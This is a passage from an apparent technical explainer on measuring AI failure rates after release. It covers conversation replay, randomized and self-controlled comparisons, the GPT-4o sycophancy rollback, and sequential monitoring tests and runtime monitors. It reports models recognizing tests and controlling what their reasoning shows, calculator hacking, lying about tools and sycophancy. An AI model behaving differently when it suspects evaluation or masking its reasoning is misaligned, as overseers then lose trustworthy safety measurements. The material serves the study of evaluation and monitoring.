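Conventional tests were easy to recognize, largely because of their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also look like tests, such as when people try out the model's abilities or paste in homework. The simulation scored slightly lower than real use on all three measures. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool throws an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If the chat simulation had fewer such surprises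 than real use, it also lacked some of the conditions in which agents go wrong.

Newer models showed more awareness of being tested when coding tasks were replayed. In the replay of 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found a much higher rate of 50.6% in its own tests of Astra at the highest reasoning setting. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

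That check can remove only the suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning. OpenAI relies more on the judge's 42.6% result. But the judge was a different model comparing two runs side by side, so its guesses are only indirect evidence of what Astra noticed during a single run. The problem seems to be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

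### A version that outsiders can run

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

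The old public chats worked better than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly identified the better of two models for a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate.

It did much worse on the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agent work, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they gave an agent little to do. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the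 error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without seeing the model's reasoning.

Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models also scored by Petri, Anthropic's automated test for high-stakes misbehavior, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because dangerous tendencies show up in ordinary chats or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models, and they had no private data from the other companies to check the rates against.

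### What old conversations can't contain

Replay will usually miss failures that are too rare for the sample size. OpenAI reports that the lowest failure rate it could practically detect in its experiments was about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If a developer samples one group of conversations at 50 times the normal rate, each failure found there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure in the final estimate. The developer has to know in advance which conversations are risky.

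New kinds of failure must be even more common to be detected, because the auditor has to notice them without being told what to look for. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of failure. The researchers assumed that the auditor would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, the result rules out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies.

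A new tool is a harder problem, because replaying more old conversations doesn't help. Suppose a developer releases a new model together with a new shared memory. None of the old conversations contains a note from that memory or a request that relies on it, so replaying ten million of them would test the model thoroughly in the old configuration but hardly at all in the one that will ship. The developer could add the memory to the simulated environment, but would have to make up its contents, which again means guessing what users will do. The designed experiments described earlier are better for testing a new combination of parts.

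Users also change what they ask for. If a new model can work alone for a day, people will start giving it day-long jobs they never gave its predecessor. Williams and colleagues found that changes in conversations caused only modest errors, but they studied four closely related models over about seven months. They caution against assuming that the errors would stay modest after a big jump in what a model can do.

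The replay also stops after one turn, which is a single reply for a chat model but may be a long run of tool calls for a coding agent. Early trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Everything before the replayed turn comes from real use of earlier models, so if the new model tends to lose track of instructions or build on its own mistakes over many turns, those failures may never appear in the replay.

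## What should a failure rate be compared with?

Suppose that on 1 June a developer adds persistent memory to its assistant. The assistant's 100,000 users reported 280 harms in May and 420 in June, a 50% rise. The rise is a reason to suspect memory, but it doesn't show that memory caused the extra harms. To test that, the developer needs a control, and the result can depend heavily on which control it chooses.

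In this example the memory is harmless. A fifth of the users are heavy users, and 1% of them reported a harm in May, compared with 0.1% of light users. The June update also made the "report a problem" button easier to find, which raised both rates by half. Memory is optional, and 80% of heavy users switch it on, compared with 20% of light users.

| Comparison | Rate under study | Rate in the control | Ratio |
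|---|---|---|---|
| All users: June against May | 0.42% | 0.28% | 1.5 |
| June: users who switched memory on against users who didn't | 0.83% | 0.23% | 3.6 |
| Users who switched memory on: June against May | 0.83% | 0.55% | 1.5 |
| June: a random half given memory against a random half without it | 0.42% | 0.42% | 1.0 |

The true ratio is 1.0, and only the randomized comparison finds it.

### The period before

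Comparing failure rates before and after adding memory mixes its effect with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new button, a school holiday or a news story about AI. Failure rates also drift within a single release. For AI tools that predict medical outcomes, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends formal tests that compare the period before with the period after. These tests limit how often chance causes a false alarm, but they can't show whether the memory or the button caused a real change. The paper also recommends testing separately whether the inputs have changed, which here would show whether people had started giving the assistant different tasks.

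Repeated use can also change people, with or without the new feature. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a survey, or one with no personal information. Between the first and fifth sessions, feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.7 points in the memory group and about 0.6 points in the group without personal information, a difference well within chance. Someone who saw only the memory group would probably conclude that memory caused the rise.

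### Confounding by use

The largest error in the table comes from comparing people who switched memory on with people who didn't. Half of those who switched it on are heavy users, compared with 6% of the others. Heavy use makes people more likely both to switch memory on and to report a harm, so memory use and reported harms go together even though neither causes the other. Epidemiologists call this confounding. The same bias can arise when a developer compares people who use many tools with people who use few, or long conversations with short ones.

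Real users do differ in this way beforehand. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before giving them a chatbot. They estimated that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have already used AI for companionship or emotional support. If heavy users turned out to be lonelier, some of that loneliness could have come before their heavy use.

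Comparing heavy users only with other heavy users would fix the comparison in the invented example, because 1.5% of them reported a harm in June with or without memory. In practice, the developer has to know which differences between users matter, and has to measure them before June because memory may change how much people use the assistant.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable even if the developer doesn't know which users are heavy users. If the developer gives memory to a random 50,000 of its 100,000 users and keeps the rest on the old version, each half will contain about 10,000 heavy users and 40,000 light ones. Apart from chance differences, the halves will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to measure. If memory has no effect on harm, each half should report about 210 harms, and the ratio between the two counts should fall between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 95% of such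 experiments.

Developers often hold back far fewer people, because they want most users to have the new feature. A group of 5,000 would report only about 21 harms, and chance could then put the ratio anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.55. A genuine rise of half would be easy to miss. (Checking the result every day and stopping when it looks alarming causes a separate problem with false alarms.)

The comparison should also be between everyone assigned memory and everyone assigned the old version, even if some people in the memory group switch the feature off. Moving those people into the control group would bring the confounding back, since people who have just had a bad experience may be the most likely to switch it off. Comparing by assignment understates the effect on people who use the memory, but it measures the effect of releasing the feature.

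User reports can be inaccurate even in a randomized trial. Users can usually tell whether their assistant remembers them, and that may change what they notice or complain about. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose chatbot had memory rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for people whose chatbot didn't. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, 41% of the people whose chatbot remembered data from a wearable device praised that feature, but they rated its recommendations about the same as the control group did. A developer can reduce this problem by having graders label a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which group each came from, although mentions of past sessions may reveal the group in some cases.

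### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI study

An experiment by MIT and OpenAI includes both randomized comparisons and comparisons that depend on what people chose to do. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The table gives some of the main regression results, which adjust for people's earlier scores.

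| | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The figures for voice and topic are all small differences between groups. The figures for time are slopes, so their size can't be compared directly with those differences. People who spent more time with the chatbot also socialized less with other people.

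The findings on time spent with ChatGPT are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't assign how long people used it. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and also used the chatbot for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't correct for a breakup that happened later. For emotional dependence and problematic use, the starting scores were measured after a week of chatbot use, so they already included any effect of that week.

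The comparisons of voice and text are stronger, but they aren't purely randomized either, because the published figures adjust for time spent, which depended on the group. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. If voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer does harm, that harm is part of the effect of voice, and the adjustment removes it. The adjustment can also undo the balance that randomization created, because it compares people who spent similar amounts of time. Six minutes a day is about average with the engaging voice, but someone who types to a chatbot for that long is unusually keen.

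A developer studying memory can make the same mistake by dividing each group's harms by its hours of use. The hourly harm rate is worth knowing, but if memory doubles the time people spend with the assistant, they could experience twice as many harms while that rate stays the same.

Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks of the study, but Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot. They note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

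A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games, each for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

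In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomized how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship, whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot had a memory. Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, but it made people see the chatbot as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points on a 100-point scale.

The conclusion about emotional conversations depended on the comparison group. After a month of conversations, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, while the politics group was better off. Emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, but taken the place of something more beneficial. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly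 assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

Much longer studies exist, but they weren't randomized. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, probably through reduced human contact. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for drop-out relies on assumptions about the other 63% that nobody can fully check. The randomized trials give little sign that a few weeks of ordinary use makes people lonelier, but they are too short to rule out harm from a year of heavy use. The year-long survey can't establish that use caused the lower well-being.

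### When users share a workspace

Randomizing individual users works only if there is no spillover, which occurs when one user's version of the assistant affects another user. In a shared workspace, for example, an assistant with memory might save a wrong instruction and later copy it into a team document. The assistant of a colleague in the control group could then read the document and make the same mistake.

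Suppose that memory causes harm. Teams without it report 10 harms per 1,000 users. A user's own memory adds 5 per 1,000. Shared documents add another 4 for everyone on the team if half the team has memory, and 8 if the whole team does.

| | With memory | Without memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each team gets memory | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Whole teams get memory or don't | 23 | 10 | 13 |

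The experiment that splits teams finds a difference of 5, but launching memory for everyone would add 13. The experiment understates the harm by more than half because spillover raised the control group's rate.

The solution is to randomize whole workspaces. This takes more users, because people on the same team do similar work and have similar problems, so each additional teammate supplies less new information. With m users per workspace and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of teammates, the required sample grows by a factor of

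1 + (m − 1)ρ

For teams of 50 and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the developer needs about twice as many users. Spillover between workspaces would remain, for instance through a public code library.

### The same model without the feature

A developer can also give the same model the same requests with memory on and with memory off. This comparison doesn't rely on user reports, so neither the new button nor differences between users can affect the result. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used this kind of comparison to study sycophancy. In several models, adding a profile built from the user's past conversations was associated with more agreement. Llama 4 Scout did not show this increase, possibly because it was poor at building the profiles.

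A memory also makes the prompt longer and adds personal details, and either change might affect the reply even if the details were about someone else. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore compared the effects of profiles that matched the user and profiles that didn't. An effect that appears only with matched profiles comes from the information about that user, while one that appears with both probably comes from having any personal material in the prompt.

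This control keeps the requests fixed, as replayed conversations do, but memory may change what people ask. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster with the memory chatbot than with the one without personal information. The finding was exploratory, and people's own ratings of how much they had shared showed no such difference. If the effect is real, this control would miss any harm that comes from users gradually revealing more.

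### The same users before and after

Comparing each user with themselves removes every stable difference between people, including differences that nobody measured. Farrington (1995), in *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation*, developed a version called the self-controlled case series. It uses data only on people who were harmed. For each person, the analyst marks a risk window, such as the first two weeks after vaccination, and tests whether the harms fell in those windows more often than chance would predict.

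Take a person whose usual rate of harm is λ, and who spends e₁ days in the risk window and e₀ days outside it. If the exposure multiplies the rate by r, and the person had exactly one harm, the probability that it fell in the window is

λre₁ / (λe₀ + λre₁) = re₁ / (e₀ + re₁)

The usual rate λ cancels out, so heavy and light users can go into the same analysis even if the developer doesn't know how much their risks differ.

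Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, work through an example with ten children from the Oxford area who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. The suspected cause was a strain of mumps virus in one type of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and the risk window ran from 15 to 35 days after the injection. Nine of the children had a full 21-day window during the year. Five of those nine became ill inside the window, and four in the other 344 days:

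(5 / 21) / (4 / 344) ≈ 20.5

This suggests that meningitis was about 20 times as common in the window, but the estimate doesn't account for age. Nine of the ten illnesses came in the first half of the year, when the children also had their injections. The tenth child had no risk window but still helps to show how the illness varies with age. Allowing for two age groups reduces the ratio to 12.0, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 48.3. Dividing the year into 32 age groups raises it to 16.0. Ten cases were enough to show a link but not to measure its size. A larger set of records confirmed the link, and the UK changed the vaccines it used.

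The researchers had hospital records of the cases but no reliable count of the children those hospitals served. Similarly, developers often have many reports but no record of how many people used each configuration. Without those counts, the method still gives a ratio but not the failure rate itself.

Persistent memory is harder to study this way than a vaccine. If everyone switches it on when it launches on 1 June, its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that happened that day. In the invented example, the users who switched memory on reported 176 harms in May and 264 in June, which gives an incorrect ratio of 1.5. Reports from users without memory also rose by half, from 104 to 156, so including them would show that something else had changed. Launching memory for different users on different, randomly chosen dates would be better still.

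Memory also stays on and fills up over time, whereas the method works best when the exposure is brief and the harm is sudden. Whitaker and colleagues warn that when risk windows are long or open-ended, the result can depend on how the analyst divides age into intervals. The same presumably applies to calendar time.

The most important assumption is that a harm doesn't affect later exposure. A user who has a bad experience may put off switching memory on, which makes the weeks before the switch look unusually safe. Whitaker and colleagues give an example involving polio vaccine and a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. In the two weeks before the third dose, the obstruction was 0.18 times as common as usual, probably because sick infants had to recover before getting the vaccine. Counting those weeks as normal time made the obstruction look 2.14 times as common as usual 14 to 27 days after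 the dose. Treating them separately lowered the figure to 1.91, but even that was misleading, since further analyses didn't confirm any link.

The method also doesn't control for differences in one person's use over time. A programmer might switch memory on for a large, unfamiliar project, and the project rather than memory might cause the failures.

### Outcomes that the change should not affect

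A developer can test for bias by repeating the analysis with a negative control, an outcome that memory shouldn't affect. If memory appears to affect it, something is wrong with the comparison. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the exposure, here memory, must not cause the negative-control outcome, and that outcome must be open to the same biases as the one under study.

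For the assistant, billing complaints would be a good comparison. Memory doesn't change anyone's bill, but a more visible button makes it easier to complain about anything. If billing complaints also rose by half in June, the developer should suspect the button. They would be a poor comparison if memory were a paid extra, since memory could then cause billing complaints directly. The developer also couldn't use them to detect whether people had started giving the assistant riskier tasks, because riskier tasks wouldn't affect bills. To check for that, the developer might count errors in a tool that has no access to the memory.

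An exposure can also serve as a negative control. A dark color theme can't make an assistant delete files, but heavy users may be more likely to choose one. If people with the dark theme also report three times as many harms as everyone else, the 3.6-fold ratio for memory is much weaker evidence that memory causes harm.

Timing offers another check, because a feature can't have an effect before it starts working. Older people who got flu vaccines had fewer hospital stays for pneumonia even before flu season began, which suggests they were healthier to start with. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, when it had nothing to remember. Confounding is unlikely to explain this, since assignment was random. A footnote in the paper suggests that the cause may be the chatbot's standing instructions,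 which told it to personalize its replies. The trial therefore tested memory and new instructions together.

A negative control can also be used to correct the result, but only if the bias is equally strong for both outcomes. If harms and billing complaints both rose by half, dividing 1.5 by 1.5 gives 1.0, the right answer in this example. Another method measures the spread of apparent effects across dozens of negative controls, which shows how large an effect bias and chance can produce when the true effect is zero. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what will count as no effect, because otherwise it is easy to explain away an inconvenient result.

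### A good control with the wrong outcome: GPT-4o

Even a well-controlled comparison can miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

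OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one before release in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The results were favorable, and so were most of the company's automated tests. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and launched the new version.

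People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could raise the scores that were supposed to reveal problems. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kinds of ratings, so it was a poor independent check.

The training changes may have interacted badly. OpenAI had tested several of them separately, including the new feedback signal, better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

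The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The account doesn't give the size of the A/B test or how often the model's replies were sycophantic before and after the update, so outsiders can't work out the smallest test that could have caught the problem with the right measure. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B results look good.

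## How can a failure rate be checked repeatedly without false alarms?

Once a developer has chosen a control, it will want to compare failure rates daily or weekly, because a real problem could harm many people before the final result is in. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data. If each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19% over ten evenly spaced looks and about 37% over a hundred. Sequential tests can keep the total chance at 5% however often the developer looks. But they rely on an estimate of how many failures to expect when nothing is wrong, and a bad estimate can cause more false alarms than repeated looks do.

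### The cost of looking often

Ten separate experiments would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Ten looks at one growing set of data do so less often, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated probabilities of this kind in 1969. In an interview in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) recalled first working on early-stopping methods during the war, when inspectors could pass or fail a batch of fuses after a small sample if the answer was already clear. Doctors also have an ethical reason to stop a trial early, but they run the same risk of a chance finding as a tester conducting an adaptive search.

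### The test used for vaccines

Vaccine safety researchers often use the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares two explanations of the harms seen so far: that the rate is normal, or that it is higher by whatever factor fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If k harms have occurred and m were expected, the evidence for a raised rate is

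(m − k) + k ln(k / m)

when k is greater than m, and zero otherwise. The test raises an alarm when this number reaches a critical value. Researchers set that value in advance so that the chance of a false alarm, over all the looks until a planned end, is 5%.

Suppose a developer's assistant normally fails in 0.1% of runs, and the developer plans to stop monitoring after 20,000 runs, in which it would expect 20 failures. The critical value is then 3.63. After 10,000 runs, the developer expects 10 failures. Seeing 19 by that point would give evidence of 3.20, which is too low for an alarm, but seeing 20 would give 3.86 and trigger one.

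Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, describe an early live use. Every week, they checked records from eight US health plans for four conditions after a new meningitis vaccine. One was a low platelet count, for which the evidence had to reach 2.86 to set off an alarm. A single case in week 12 raised it to 1.58. A second case that week would have set off an alarm, but none came, and the evidence fell as the expected number of cases grew. By week 106, after almost 120,000 doses, there had been two cases against 0.73 expected, and the evidence was 0.74. None of the four conditions had set off an alarm.

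That result can't show whether the test finds real harms. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people month by month. The test would have raised an alarm for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, on 30 September 2021, based on 11 cases among people aged 18 to 39 after a first dose of an mRNA vaccine, when about 1.6 were expected. Korea's health agency didn't recognize the link until March 2022. The test raised no alarm for a bowel condition used as a negative control.

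The lead of more than five months may overstate the advantage. Korean doctors may have diagnosed myocarditis more often because reports from other countries had already alerted them to it. The insurance records also take about three months, and sometimes more than six, to become available. When Lieu and colleagues replayed the records for a rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999, the alarm came at about the same time as doctors' voluntary reports.

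### Evidence that can be checked at any time

MaxSPRT needs a planned end, but developers may not know how long a configuration will stay in use. E-values don't need one. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. If each new batch of data has its own e-value, the developer can multiply them together and check the running product at any time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) applies this to drug approval. A regulator that approves a drug when the product reaches 1/κ has at most a probability κ of approving one that doesn't meet its standard. A 5% limit gives a threshold of 20, the same as in the betting audits of Zhou and colleagues.

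Suppose a developer tests many harmless configurations, and each test stops and raises an alarm as soon as its evidence reaches 20. At most 5% of these tests will ever raise an alarm, no matter how often the developer checks. Stopping a fair bet early can't make it profitable, so the average evidence across all the tests is still at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those tests alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

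To test whether a failure rate has doubled, the developer divides the probability of seeing k failures at twice the normal rate by their probability at the normal rate. If failures occur independently, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

E = 2ᵏ × exp(−m)

Each observed failure doubles the evidence, and each expected failure divides it by about 2.72. If 10 failures are expected, 18 observed failures bring the evidence to about 12, which is too low to raise an alarm. A 19th doubles it to about 24, which raises one.

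The table shows how many failures each test needs before it raises an alarm.

| Failures expected so far | Ordinary test, single look | MaxSPRT, ending at 20 expected | E-value for a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 | 34 |

With 10 failures expected, the freedom to look after every run costs three or four extra failures before an alarm.

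### Speed against false alarms

If the failure rate has doubled, the e-value test takes about 8,000 runs of this assistant, with about 16 failures, to reach the threshold of 20. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would cut the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.1%, but the test would then take about 18,000 runs, a little over twice as many.

Smaller increases are much harder to detect. A test for a doubled rate tends to lose evidence over time if the true increase is less than about 44%. To cover several possibilities, the developer can average the e-values for, say, a 25% rise, a doubling and a tenfold rise, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. MaxSPRT adjusts to the size of the increase automatically, but small increases still take longer to detect. Kulldorff and Silva calculated that a test that ends at 20 expected harms detects a doubled rate 92% of the time, but a 50% rise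 only 45% of the time. Extending the test to 50 expected harms raises the chance of detecting a 50% rise to 80%.

MaxSPRT can also raise an alarm after a single harm if that harm comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three harms before an alarm made the test faster and more sensitive to a doubled rate. Waiting for the third harm avoids some early false alarms, so the critical value can be lower afterwards.

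A long period of normal operation can delay an alarm. Suppose an update doubles the assistant's failure rate after it has run normally for long enough to expect 100 failures. By then the e-value will typically have shrunk to less than a trillionth, and the developer would need about 87,000 more runs to detect the change. The developer should therefore start a new test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. For changes at unknown times, statisticians have developed e-detectors, which in effect keep starting new tests. A detector that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so e-detectors limit how often false alarms occur on average.

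### Thousands of configurations at once

A developer that monitors 10,000 harmless configurations, each with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, could get up to 500 false alarms. Jeong and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale because they ran separate tests for each age group, vaccine type and dose without correcting for the number of tests. They therefore treat their alarms as hypotheses to investigate.

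The strictest correction divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the tests. With 10,000 configurations, each test needs evidence of 200,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. If all the configurations have the same normal failure rate, detecting a doubled rate takes about 32,000 runs of the bad configuration instead of 8,000. Detection takes only about four times as long because evidence tends to multiply as runs accumulate.

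The harder problem is that most configurations have few users. One with 1,000 runs would normally have one failure. Monitored alone, it would need six failures to raise an alarm, but as one of 10,000 it would need 20. The developer can do better by looking for larger increases. The general formula for a rate that has risen by a factor r is

E = rᵏ × exp(−(r − 1)m)

With r = 10, ten failures are enough even after the correction. The test loses sensitivity to small increases in the failure rate, but 1,000 runs couldn't have revealed those anyway.

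A less strict correction allows false alarms to make up at most 5% of all alarms on average. If 20 configurations raise alarms, each then needs evidence of 10,000 instead of 200,000. This correction makes sense if alarms are easy to investigate, but not if every alarm takes a product offline.

### The same mathematics inside one run

A monitor that reads a trajectory while the agent is still working also checks repeatedly, once after each action. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to this case. A separate model, called a verifier, scores each action. The method then estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a run that ends in a wrong answer than in one that ends in a right answer. If this ratio were exact, raising an alarm when it reaches 20 would interrupt at most 5% of successful runs.

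The ratio is only an estimate, so the researchers set the threshold from data instead of using 20. They take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest evidence value each one reached, and choose a threshold that few of them would have crossed. The method needs only a few hundred labeled runs.

The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs.

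| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores, used directly | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's scores, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator (estimated ratio, calibrated threshold) | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught more failing runs than the other method that stayed within the limit, and the same held on the other five datasets. But a monitor that interrupts 31% of successful runs would make most products unusable. Stopping doubtful runs early on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, saved 16% of the computing but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

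A stricter limit on false alarms requires more calibration data. With the researchers' settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit requires about 10,200. A product with a million successful runs a day could have up to 50,000 false alarms a day at the 5% limit and up to 1,000 at the 0.1% limit.

A simpler monitor may do about as well as E-valuator. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold using complete outputs known to be safe, so it allows for repeated checks. On mathematics problems, this monitor caught nearly as many wrong answers as E-valuator and caught them earlier, after about half the steps. E-valuator caught more failures in one set of harmful conversations, and the simpler monitor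 caught more in another.

The choice of verifier affected detection more than the choice of statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset when they used a verifier trained to spot harm as the text appears. They caught fewer than 80% in a different dataset, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety model. On the mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words reduced the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

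None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could stop an agent from taking a harmful action with its tools. The agents in the E-valuator study did use tools, but a failure there meant a wrong answer.

### When the expected rate is wrong

The 5% guarantee holds only if the developer's expected number of failures is right. If the normal rate is 20% higher than the developer assumed, the limit on false alarms for the doubled-rate test rises from 5% to about 21%. If it is more than 44% higher, a false alarm is certain if the test runs long enough. The limit also rises to about 22% if failures always come in pairs, perhaps because one outage affects two runs, even when the average rate is right.

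According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, one of vaccine researchers' first sequential analyses made an older whooping cough vaccine look less likely to cause seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what trials had led them to expect. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, probably because data collection had improved. An AI developer that improves the grader counting its model's failures could similarly mistake a change in measurement for a change in the failure rate. Regrading old conversations causes another problem because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, sequential tests assume that data already tested will stay the same.

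The guarantee can fail badly on real data. In an August 2026 experiment reported in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu attached a detector based on e-values to software that corrects forecasts as new data arrive. The detector assumes that forecast errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If that were true, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have produced an alarm. On five real data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather, all 135 runs produced one, although no one had corrupted the data.

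The mathematics and the code were not at fault, because the same detector raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption. Han and Qu then fed the complete system artificial data that did not change over time, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's own corrections had evidently made its errors depend on one another. Switching to e-detectors didn't help, since they raised alarms in all 135 runs.

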